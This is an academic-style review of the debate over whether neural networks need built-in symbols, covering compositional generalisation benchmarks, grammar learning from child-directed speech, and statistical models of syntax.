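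### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument and the connectionist replies

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had made the best-known case for symbols in 1988. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats", they argued, can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system guarantees this, because both sentences contain the same symbols and follow the same rule. A traditional network could learn to handle one sentence and fail on the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might succeed by implementing a symbolic system, but said that the symbols would then explain thought, with the network serving only as hardware.

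The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky looked for a position between the two sides. In 1988 he proposed that networks approach symbolic systems in the limit but realise them only approximately in practice, according to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored. He also worked out how a network could store a structure in a list of numbers.

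The difficulty is word order. Suppose that a network represents "cats" by the vector (1, 2) and "dogs" by (3, 1), and represents a sentence by adding up its words. Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to (4, 3). Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, multiplies the vector for each word by a vector for its role and then adds the results:

Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ

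Here *f*ᵢ is the vector for a word, *r*ᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the two sentences become different tables:

| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

With less tidy role vectors, the numbers for the two words mix and the structure is no longer visible. A simple calculation can still recover each word exactly, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky had shown that a network could represent symbolic structure, but he had built that structure into his designs. In 1990 he wrote that learning rules did not yet seem powerful enough for networks to learn linguistic representations themselves. He added that if networks ever did learn them, researchers would still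 need an analysis like his to explain how.

Other connectionists rejected symbols more firmly. *Letting structure emerge*, by McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), replied to a companion article by Griffiths, Chater, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2010), which recommended starting with the problem that the mind solves and working down to the mechanism. McClelland and his colleagues answered that this approach goes wrong if the mind is not solving the supposed problem. In their view, a child learning a language is not trying to choose a grammar, and structures such as grammars are "occasionally useful but often misleading" descriptions of what simpler processes produce. An anthill, for example, can be several metres high and full of passages, but no ant has a plan of it. The passages are a by-product of ants carrying dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest.

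McClelland and colleagues also argued that a tree cannot capture every similarity among animals. Predatory birds, fish and mammals, for example, share properties that their prey lack, even though they belong to different branches. A program that selects a single fixed form, such as a tree, will miss these similarities, whereas a network's weights can represent a blend of several structures. They described a network that learned to complete statements such as "canary can …". It learned to separate plants from animals first and different kinds of animal later, without being given a tree. For a while it called a goat a dog, because dogs were more common in its training.

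This was a good answer to anyone who thought that orderly categories require an explicit tree, but a weaker one to Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument was about how ideas combine. The network had also been trained on only a small set of plants and animals.

### Learning that sentences consist of phrases

Tenenbaum's group had meanwhile applied its approach to grammar. In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010) asked whether children could learn that sentences consist of nested phrases or must know it from the start.

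Their example was the English yes/no question. "The boy who is smiling is happy" becomes "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" when the "is" of the main clause moves to the front. A learner might instead guess that the first "is" moves, which would give "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Both rules work for simple sentences such as "The boy is smiling". Questions that distinguish the two rules are rare, making up less than 0.07% of sentences by one estimate from two collections of speech to children.

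The researchers took 21,671 sentences that adults had spoken to a boy called Adam between the ages of two and five. They replaced each word with its part of speech, which left 2,336 different patterns, and compared several kinds of grammar. A context-free grammar has rules for building phrases such as "a man on the moon", and it can use the same rules wherever that kind of phrase appears in a sentence. A regular grammar builds sentences from one end to the other and often has to repeat its rules for each position. The researchers also tried a plain list of all the patterns and a one-state grammar that allows any word to follow any other.

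They scored each grammar by adding the logarithm of its prior probability, which is higher for simpler grammars, to the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Simplicity | Fit to the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all patterns | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| One-state grammar | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Best hand-written regular grammar | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
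| Best hand-written context-free grammar | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The regular grammar fits the data slightly better, but it needs 169 rules, compared with 120 for the context-free grammar. The difference of 101 in the totals makes the context-free grammar about 10⁴³ times more probable. A context-free grammar scored better even on a single hour of conversation. It could also parse "Can eagles that are alive fly?", a type of question absent from the data, while rejecting "Are eagles that alive can fly?" The regular grammars could parse neither. Ordinary sentences had provided indirect evidence about a construction that did not appear in the data.

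The result depends on counting each pattern only once. When Perfors and colleagues counted every utterance, the best regular grammar won by about 10,000. The context-free grammar regained the lead, by 299, when they used a more elaborate model in which speakers sometimes repeat whole sentences from memory. They also wrote the main grammars by hand and improved them by automatic search, but did not show how a child would find one. Most importantly for the debate about symbols, their learner could represent both kinds of grammar from the beginning, as they acknowledged. They wanted to show that a learner need not be born with a preference for phrases, and assumed that it could already represent them.

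Robert Berwick and Chomsky objected that much recent work of this kind missed the original point of the poverty of the stimulus. They said that generative linguists had always assumed that sentences have phrase structure, and that the puzzle was why children's rules refer to it. A learner who knows that sentences consist of phrases could still form questions by moving the first "is". The context-free grammars do not address this, because they generate both statements and questions without a rule for turning a statement into a question. Perfors and her co-authors replied that they were asking a more basic question, and that any rule for forming questions would probably refer to the phrases their learner had found. That is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it. The objection does not undermine their finding about phrases, but it shows that the finding does not fully answer Chomsky.

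McClelland and his co-authors took the opposite view and criticized an earlier version of the work. They said context-free grammars miss subtler regularities in word use that networks capture easily.

### Symbols inside trained networks

McCoy and his co-authors have since looked for Smolensky's structures in networks that nobody designed to have them. They fitted a tensor product equation to a network's internal vectors, replaced those vectors with the equation's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. For networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters, an equation that recorded each letter and its position from both ends reproduced their behaviour at least 99.98% of the time. An equation that recorded only which letters were present did badly.

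The researchers then tested GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. Substituting the equation's vectors for the model's own lowered its average accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task. They could also edit the structure. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", for example, they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the vector for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then responded as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average.

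McCoy and colleagues interpret the remaining failures as support for Smolensky's view that networks are only approximately symbolic, though some may come from the equation rather than the model. They also had to specify the possible roles themselves and chose tasks suited to symbols. Their results still count against the view that symbols are merely a misleading description. The results count equally against the view that a learner must start with symbols, because the structure emerged in training.

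The design of such models is not entirely neutral. Griffiths and his co-authors note that the transformer's attention operation resembles the way a symbolic computer looks up items in its memory. But attention is a general mechanism, with no nouns, phrases or trees built in.

Thomas Griffiths co-wrote the 2011 article with three others and later gave up part of its argument. He and his colleagues conclude that networks now show abilities that once seemed to require a mechanism that uses symbols, such as combining familiar ideas in new ways and learning from a few examples, and that these abilities are therefore no longer good evidence that the human mind works with symbols. They still regard symbols as valuable for describing the problems that minds solve. They also note that the successful networks learned from language, mathematics and computer code, which they count as products of symbolic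 systems.

A network can also acquire the prior knowledge it needs to learn from few examples. In meta-learning, researchers train a network on a long series of small learning problems. If the categories in these problems always depend on shape, the network learns to rely on shape, and can then learn a new shape-based category from a few examples. If it is trained on categories that depend on colour, it relies on colour instead. The learned weights act as the prior in Bayes's rule. This supports the 2011 argument that prior knowledge must make up for the lack of examples, and that learners can acquire such knowledge from experience, but it removes the need to write that knowledge as an explicit tree or graph.

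The question remains open for human learners. According to Griffiths and his co-authors, networks trained on about as much experience as a child gets do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Children may therefore still need a built-in disposition towards symbols, which large language models make up for with an enormous amount of text.

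## Whether networks without built-in symbols compose and reason

If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, networks without symbols should fail tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. A person who knows what "twice" means and learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents the argument as a dilemma in which networks either cannot match this behaviour or match it only by implementing a symbolic system. Tests of behaviour mainly provide evidence about the first possibility.

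### Learning to "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. One of them is "jump opposite left after walk around left". "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. "After" puts the second part first, so the correct output is:

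```
LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP
```

A learner that has worked out what each word contributes can carry out commands it has never seen.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations. When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% of them right. A network that had seen only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the new ones right. But commands held back at random closely resemble the ones in the training set.

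In a harder test, the networks trained on "jump" only by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best network got 1.2% right. When training included eight combinations with "jump", it got only 38.3% of the others right, and with 32, it got 88.4%. The networks also did badly on commands that required more actions than any in training, with a best score of 20.8%.

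Accuracy was much higher for "turn left", at 90.3%, because turning left is also part of many other commands. But one network that correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left", so it had only approximated the rule.

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) cautioned that SCAN does not always measure the generalisation it was designed to test. Networks that did well on it did not necessarily do well on the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. The early failures also came from small recurrent networks trained only on SCAN, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

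### Practice in combining words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer design, with about 1.4 million weights, but changed the training. They used meta-learning, giving each practice problem its own small language of invented words for coloured circles or ways of arranging them. In the language they used to test both people and the network, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue.

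| Instruction | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep | red red red | "fep" repeats the circle before it three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | "blicket" puts the second circle between two copies of the first |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | "kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green | "blicket" applies first, then "kiki" |

The network received a set of worked examples and a new instruction as a single input, and had to produce the output for that instruction. It was trained on 100,000 problems, each with its own randomly generated rules. Memorising what "dax" means in one problem was therefore no help in the next, so the weights had to encode a way of working out the rules from the examples. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on a language whose rules they had kept out of training.

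Twenty-five people gave exactly the right output 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers according to their probabilities, and every time when they took its most probable answers. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as turning every word into a single circle. The researchers had put such mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them, so the resemblance is less impressive than it looks.

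They also adapted the method to SCAN.

| SCAN test | Best recurrent network, 2017 | Transformer with meta-learning, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands held back at random | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| New combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | 99.78% |
| Longer sequences of actions | 20.8% | 0% |

Meta-learning accounted for the improvement on "jump", since the same transformer trained without it failed on 99.27% of those commands. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar effect in another task, where a network trained by meta-learning could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

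### Whether the training supplied the symbols

Lake and Baroni added no symbolic machinery to their network, but they trained it on problems generated by a symbolic program. The program created each language's rules and applied them exactly to produce the answers. For SCAN, the researchers also swapped the meanings of words of the same type from one problem to the next. This amounts to a strong hint, absent from the original training set, that "jump" and "walk" behave alike.

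The symbols were therefore in the training data, not in the network. The result counts against the claim that a standard network cannot behave systematically, but it leaves open whether one could learn to do so without training on problems that a symbolic system produced. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that no child learns from thousands of artificial grammars, although they suggest that children may also get better at combining words through practice. They also acknowledge that their network cannot handle problems unlike those it was trained on.

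Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that this limit is tight. They gave the network 100 new instructions in the same language and varied which words stood for which colours. It always got 51 right and always got 25 wrong. Whether it got the other 24 right depended on the choice of words and colours, which should make no difference. On one instruction, it was right 62% of the time if the new colour was green, but only 16% if it was yellow. The network could learn rules that repeated a circle between two and eight times, as in its training, but not rules that repeated it nine times or just once. For rules outside this range, it could not even copy an answer already among its examples. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, likewise conclude that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow definition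 of meta-learning.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that good behaviour would not be enough. They imagine a language with only four sentences: "*a* sees *a*", "*a* sees *b*", "*b* sees *a*" and "*b* sees *b*". A mind could store all four as a list and use them perfectly. But the list would not explain why everyone who understands "*a* sees *b*" also understands "*b* sees *a*", since a list could just as easily contain only three of the sentences. On this reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic, which no test score can provide.

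This is faithful to the 1988 argument, and the new failures undermine the claim that Lake and Baroni's network had met the challenge. They are weaker evidence about how the network compares with people, because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give their new instructions to human participants. They also provide little evidence about large language models, which have far more weights and much more varied training.

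### The argument of "Whither symbols"

*Whither symbols*, by Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, extends the case to large language models. As examples of composition, it cites a model that wrote a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, and an image generator that drew a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. In one study, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared. The sentences were generally grammatical, so the novelty did not come merely from mistakes.

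They also apply the same standard to people. Both people and language models, for example, sometimes judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. If people are only roughly systematic, a roughly systematic network may describe them better than a perfect symbolic system would. Griffiths and his co-authors admit that a gap remains. A misspelling or changed capitalization can alter how a model responds to a dangerous request, which is hard to reconcile with a firm grasp of rules.

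Their conclusion that such behaviour is no longer good evidence for symbols in the human mind depends on the networks not using symbols internally. McCoy and colleagues have since argued that the networks do use them, citing symbolic structure they found inside trained models. In their view, symbols matter both in the data that networks learn from and in how the networks process it, so psychologists cannot do without symbols just because networks succeed. But because the match between the networks' processing and a symbolic system is only approximate, they also reject Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that successful networks are merely the hardware on which such a system runs. Thomas McCoy co-wrote both articles, and the second builds on the first more than it disputes it.

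### Knowing a language and using it to think

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, argue that critics who point to language models' reasoning mistakes and admirers who point to their fluent prose both confuse two abilities. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. A model may therefore have excellent grammar and write well but be bad at arithmetic or other reasoning.

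The group, which includes Tenenbaum, bases the distinction on studies of the human brain. Scans show a network of areas that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language to brain damage, can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect.

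Mahowald and his co-authors say that language models reached formal competence at about the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it the opening words that Sutskever, Martens and Hinton had used in 2011, "The meaning of life is", and it continued with "something simple that has nothing to do with who we are". Its next sentence made less sense, but both sentences were grammatical.

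They found functional competence much patchier. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but not reliably three-digit ones, and GPT-4 still had trouble with large numbers. They concluded that learning to predict words teaches a model grammar but does not seem enough to teach it to reason. They did not rule out reasoning, but expected successful systems to have separate components for language and thought, either built in by engineers or formed during training.

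The examples quickly became outdated, but part of the diagnosis has held up, because developers used more than word prediction to produce today's reasoning. Griffiths and his co-authors describe further training in which models learn to work through a problem in written steps, sometimes with a symbolic program checking the results.

### Tenenbaum's world models

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, Tenenbaum (2026) builds on this distinction. He accepts that even GPT-2 captures much of formal competence, and notes that such models can predict activity in the brain's language areas and which sentences people will read slowly. But he thinks intelligence begins with the ability to model the world and choose actions likely to achieve one's goals. Mice can do this without language and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. He contrasts "growing up"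 from such a core with "scaling up" a system that starts with only a way of learning patterns.

In 2011 Tenenbaum's group argued that thought needs symbols and structures, and he now proposes probabilistic programs as those structures. These are computer programs in which some steps are random draws, so each run produces one possible course of events. To reason from an observation, a computer can run the program many times, discard the runs that contradict the observation, and find what the remaining runs have in common.

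Scientists used to write these programs by hand, one for each kind of problem. Tenenbaum and his colleagues now suggest that the mind writes a small new program for each situation, using only the factors that seem relevant. They call this a model synthesis architecture. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a prototype and tested it on stories about sports, including canoe races. It works in five steps:

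1. A language model translates the story into fragments of code. "In the first race, Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay" becomes a condition that the program must satisfy, and "How hard did Sam try in the first race?" becomes a query. At this stage "lost" and "effort" are only labels.
2. The language model writes down relevant background knowledge in English, for instance that strength varies from athlete to athlete and that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
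3. It lists which factors depend on which. Here, strength and effort determine speed, and speed determines who wins.
4. It turns all this into a complete probabilistic program, which gives the labels a definite meaning.
5. A separate, general-purpose procedure runs the program and calculates the answer.

In the first three steps, the language model also scores several candidate versions and passes on the best.

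A simplified program with invented numbers shows what the last step adds. In it, each athlete is equally likely to be weak (1) or strong (2), the team with the higher total wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Before the race, Sam has a 50% chance of being strong. In the runs where Sam and Kay beat Val and Gale, Sam is strong 69% of the time. If Val and Harper then beat Sam and Ness, the figure falls back to 50%.

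New information may require a new factor. One participant suggested that Kay had slept badly and could barely stay awake. If the program treats Kay as weak for that reason, the first race alone raises the chance that Sam is strong to 80%, because Sam must have contributed more to the win.

In three experiments, Wong and colleagues compared the prototype's judgements with people's. The prototype generally agreed with the participants about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. It matched people better than the language model did on its own, whether the model answered directly or reasoned in writing first.

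The language model was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. Testing the same model with and without the programs fairly measured what the programs added, but it does not show how a leading model of late 2026 would do without them. The researchers also scored systems on similarity to human judgements, so a system that reasoned better than people could score badly.

The prototype also depends heavily on learned symbols. A neural network with no built-in grammar or logic selects the factors, specifies how they are related and writes the code. Human designers supplied the programming language and the procedure that runs the program, and they gave the network worked examples from other stories at each stage. The prototype supports Tenenbaum's view that explicit models help with reasoning, but it also shows that a network can learn to construct them.

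### How Tenenbaum's evidence has aged

Tenenbaum's claim that language models lack a proper grasp of the physical world relies on *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023; journal version January 2025). The researchers showed five models photographs of wooden block towers and asked whether each tower was stable. The best model, GPT-4V, did only slightly better than chance, although it could name the colours of the blocks. People were right 65.6% of the time. In another test, the models saw diagrams of two colliding balls and judged whether ball B would have gone through a gate if ball A had not been there. GPT-4V gave the maximum rating of 100 every time.

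Tenenbaum calls these models "cutting-edge", but GPT-4V dates from 2023 and its closest rival, Claude 3, from early 2024. More recent results are mixed:

- In *PhysicsMind* (2026), GPT-5 got 70% of questions about centres of mass and about levers right. Scores across all models and topics ranged from 25%, about the level of guessing, to 85%.
- In *WorldBench* (2026), the best model on questions about intuitive physics, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.7%.
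- In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), a small model trained on one set of block towers judged 94% of similar towers correctly, but only 60% of towers in real photographs from the collection that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues had used.

These tests suggest that the weakness was real and persisted in models after GPT-4V. The drop from 94% to 60% also fits Tenenbaum's complaint that networks generalise poorly beyond their training data. But all three studies, from early 2026, tested 2025 models, so they cannot show that the leading models of late 2026 have the same weakness. The title of a September study of physical reasoning about videos, *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), suggests a subtler difference between models and people.

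Tenenbaum's second piece of evidence is the uneven performance of language models in mathematics. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard contest for American high school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. A year earlier, OpenAI's o1 matched the top 0.1% of students on the AIME but could not play noughts and crosses properly.

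Few people who get a perfect score in the harder contest would struggle with the easier one, so the scores are good evidence that GPT-5.2 did not learn mathematics as people do. But they do not show much about the limits of what networks can learn, because the score in the children's contest is a single result from a model that is now a year old. Success in even harder contests would not prove that the gap has closed, since Tenenbaum's point is that success at hard tasks does not guarantee success at easy ones.

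### What the Olympiad proofs show

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad must write full proofs, not just final answers as in the AIME. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six Olympiad problems, and a separate system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they earned enough points for a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that let a program check every step.

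In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose instead of a formal language.

A proof is a demanding test of symbolic reasoning because one invalid step can ruin it. The models could not simply have copied their proofs from their training text, since the organisers set new problems each year. The 2025 results therefore count against the view that a system needs a built-in symbolic engine to construct difficult proofs. They do not show that a system can reason without symbols, which may enter its reasoning in at least three ways.

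A network without built-in symbols may develop them during training, as McCoy and his co-authors found on much simpler tasks. The proofs provide no evidence about this, because a finished proof does not show what happened inside the network that wrote it.

A model can also use symbols by writing them down. To multiply 347 by 26, it can write that 347 × 20 is 6,940, that 347 × 6 is 2,082, and that the sum is 9,022. Each line stores an intermediate result exactly, and the model can read it back when needed. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) proposes that symbols are primarily tools for communicating with others, which a thinker can also use to communicate with itself. On this view, thinking consists of patterns of neural activity, which symbols describe and guide. Human mathematicians also rely on written notation, so a model's use of it does not make its reasoning less genuine.

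Finally, the symbols may be in tools outside the network. A proof checker, for example, is a conventional program that applies the rules of logic exactly and rejects any step that breaks them. Models can use proof checkers while they work, and developers can use them in training to reward valid reasoning. In either case, part of the model's reliability comes from a hand-written symbolic system.

Like Tenenbaum's prototype, this arrangement uses a network to write formal code and a conventional program to work out the consequences, but the two differ in which part controls the process. Tenenbaum objects that in today's AI, language is the source of thinking and everything else is a tool, which he considers backward. Models that start from language have nonetheless reached gold-medal standard in Olympiad mathematics. His case for the alternative now rests more on how people think, and on how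 little data they need to learn, than on what language models cannot do.

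## The claim that statistics over word strings cannot capture sentence structure

Everaert and colleagues made a claim about grammar alone, whereas Tenenbaum's group had made one about thought in general. They argued that the rules of a language refer to phrases and how they nest, a property linguists call structure dependence, while statistical methods work on linear strings of words. They concluded that such methods cannot draw the distinctions that speakers draw.

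Everaert and his co-authors think the first step is true but puzzling. They argue that no rule of grammar counts words, even though counting words is much simpler than building trees. In their view, the part of the mind that works out meaning has no access to word order, and order matters only because people have to speak or sign one word after another. The case against statistics would hold even if only some rules depended on structure, as long as the statistical methods could not represent that structure.

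### Where "anybody" can appear

"The book I bought did not appeal to anybody" is good English, but "The book I bought appealed to anybody" is not. In sentences like these, "anybody" needs a negative word such as "not". A learner who concluded that "not" only has to come before "anybody" would be wrong, as Everaert and colleagues show with "The book I did not buy appealed to anybody", which is still bad English. The rule also fails in Japanese, where the negative element is part of the verb and follows "nani-mo", the counterpart of "anything".

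The trees show what distinguishes the good sentence from the bad one. In simplified form, the good one looks like this:

```
                 S
            /         \
         NP             P
       /    \        /  |  \
 the book    R     did not  VP
             |             /  \
         I bought     appeal  to anybody
```

And the bad one looks like this:

```
                 S
            /         \
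         NP             P
       /    \         /    \
 the book    R   appealed  to anybody
             |
       I did not buy
```

S is the whole sentence, NP the subject, R the relative clause, P the predicate and VP the verb phrase inside the predicate. Each point in a tree is called a node, and it dominates everything that branches down from it. One node c-commands another (the "c" stands for "constituent") if neither dominates the other and every node that dominates the first also dominates the second.

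The rule is that a negative word must c-command "anybody". In the good sentence, "not" c-commands "anybody" because the nodes above "not", P and S, are also above "anybody". In the bad sentence, the rule is broken because the nodes above "not" include R and NP, which are not above "anybody". The rule gives the right answer for all three English sentences, and it also works for Japanese if Japanese sentences have similar trees with their parts in a different order.

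The stress of a compound also depends on its structure. A "kitchen towel rack" may be a rack for kitchen towels, with the stress on "kitchen", or a towel rack in the kitchen, with the stress on "towel". Everaert and his co-authors derive both stress patterns from a single rule, which stresses the first part of a compound unless the second part is itself a compound.

These examples strongly support the first step, and Futrell and Mahowald, who reject the conclusion, also hold that linguistic structure is real. But a single pair of sentences is a weak test of a statistical model. "Not appeal to anybody" is four words long, so a model that counts four-word sequences might score the good sentence higher just because that sequence is more common than "buy appealed to anybody". The model would be right without having learned the rule. Adding "in the end" after "not" would put "not" and "anybody"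 too far apart to appear in the same four-word sequence.

### Colourless green ideas

The argument goes back to Chomsky's 1957 claim that any statistical model would have to reject both "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal. Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic syntax*, lists this among several of Chomsky's objections. Another was that probabilities mix knowledge of language with knowledge of the world, since "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons unrelated to grammar. A third was that probabilities describe the language people produce, whereas linguists want to describe the knowledge in a speaker's mind.

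Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, found that Chomsky's argument about the two sentences relied on an unstated assumption that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything that has never occurred. This is true only if the model uses observed frequencies as its probabilities. Statisticians had other methods, known as smoothing, that reserve some probability for unseen events. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had devised one of the earliest, published in 1953.

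Pereira's own model predicts each word *y* from the word *x* before it, by way of a hidden class *c*:

*P*(*y*|*x*) = Σ *P*(*y*|*c*) × *P*(*c*|*x*)

The sum runs over all the classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "green" leads to a certain class 80% of the time and that "ideas" makes up one in a thousand of the words in that class. This class alone gives "ideas" a probability of 0.0008 after "green", even if the two words have never occurred together. The classes also make the model much smaller. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a full table of word pairs has 100 million entries, while a model with 16 classes needs 320,000.

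Pereira trained a model with 16 classes on newspaper text. The model learned the classes from the text, without labels marking words as nouns or adjectives. It assigned "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a probability about 200,000 times higher than that of the same words in reverse order.

Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) concede in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings, because a plain trigram model makes the original about 38 times more probable than the reversal. They are allies of Chomsky, and one of them, Robert Berwick, co-wrote *Structures, Not Strings*.

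They then measured how far such models fall short of existing theories of syntax. They took a trigram model and a recurrent network from work by Lau, Clark and Lappin, and tested them on examples from a leading linguistics journal and a textbook, and on all 120 orders of Chomsky's five words. The models explained between 13% and 31% of the differences of degree in how acceptable people judged the sentences to be, which existing theories of syntax do not try to predict. But on contrasts between sentences chosen to isolate one grammatical property, the models did 12% to 35% worse than those theories. That is a substantial shortfall, though the two simple models still handled most of the contrasts.

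Chomsky was right that a sentence's probability does not measure its grammaticality. Futrell and Mahowald give an example from GPT-2, which assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. A fair test therefore has to compare sentences that differ only in grammar. Chomsky's own pair comes close, because both versions contain the same words.

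However, Pereira's reply does not answer the 2015 argument. His model has learned classes that appear nowhere in the text, but it predicts each word from only the previous one, so it cannot determine whether "not" c-commands "anybody".

### A bigram model that seemed to learn question formation

In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen reported that a bigram model could learn a rule that depends on sentence structure. The rule, which Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier later studied, forms "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" by moving the "is" of the main clause to the front.

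*Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus* (Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues, 2008) describes and repeats the experiment. Reali and Christiansen trained their model on 10,705 utterances that adults had addressed to children between 13 and 21 months old, none of which was a question of this type. When the model was then given right and wrong versions of 100 such questions, it chose the right version of 96. This seemed to seriously weaken the poverty of the stimulus argument, since children could apparently learn the rule from pairs of neighbouring words.

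Kam and her co-authors got 87 right with their own test sentences, then looked for the reason. One pair of test sentences was "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" Each version has only three word pairs that the other lacks. The model estimates each word pair by averaging how often the second word follows the first and how common the second word is overall. If a pair never occurred in the training data, only the second word's overall frequency contributes to the estimate. The estimates below are all on the same scale.

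| Right version | Estimate | Wrong version | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| who is | 134.84 | crying is | 7.18 |
| is crying | 0.04 | who crying | 0.04 |
| crying hurt | 0.03 | is hurt | 0.03 |

The last two rows cancel out, so only the first affects the comparison. It makes the right version about 19 times more probable, because "who is" was common in the training data. Of the 87 correct choices, 80 were due to "who is" or "that is".

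But none of those word pairs came from relative clauses. All 12 examples of "who is" were in questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 examples of "that is" were in sentences such as "That is a rose." The model had succeeded because English happens to use the same two words to introduce relative clauses. Kam and her co-authors confirmed this by marking "who" and "that" as separate words when they introduced relative clauses, and then tried other kinds of question.

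| Test | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type of question | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative "who" and "that" marked as separate words | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Relative "who" and "that" replaced by "the" | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Similar questions in Dutch | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

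A learner that had learned the rule would do well on all of these. The small amount of training data partly explains the many undecided cases, but Kam reported elsewhere that more data, including speech to older children, improved the results only modestly.

This is a convincing explanation of one model's success, and a reason to distrust any test that a learner can pass by a shortcut. Kam and her co-authors wrote that their results do not imply that other statistical models will fail, and that it remained to be seen whether a neural network could handle the other kinds of question.

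### What Berwick and colleagues said about recurrent networks

Reali and Christiansen had also trained ten recurrent networks of Elman's type. They replaced each word with one of 14 categories and gave the networks the categories for "Is the boy who". The next word should be a verb, as in "who is hungry", not an adjective, as in "who hungry is". The networks' average activation was 0.23 for verbs and 0.03 for adjectives.

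Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues (2011), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, repeated this experiment and then shortened the input.

| Input to the networks | Verb | Adjective |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the boy who" | 0.184 | 0.055 |
| "the boy who" | 0.150 | 0.054 |
| "who" | 0.173 | 0.055 |

Removing everything before "who" hardly changed the preference. The networks could have learned this preference from neighbouring word categories alone, since verbs directly followed pronouns (a category that included "who" and "that") 2,504 times in the training data, and adjectives did so only 250 times. Berwick and his co-authors wrote that for these networks "one would not go too far wrong in simply using bigrams as proxies".

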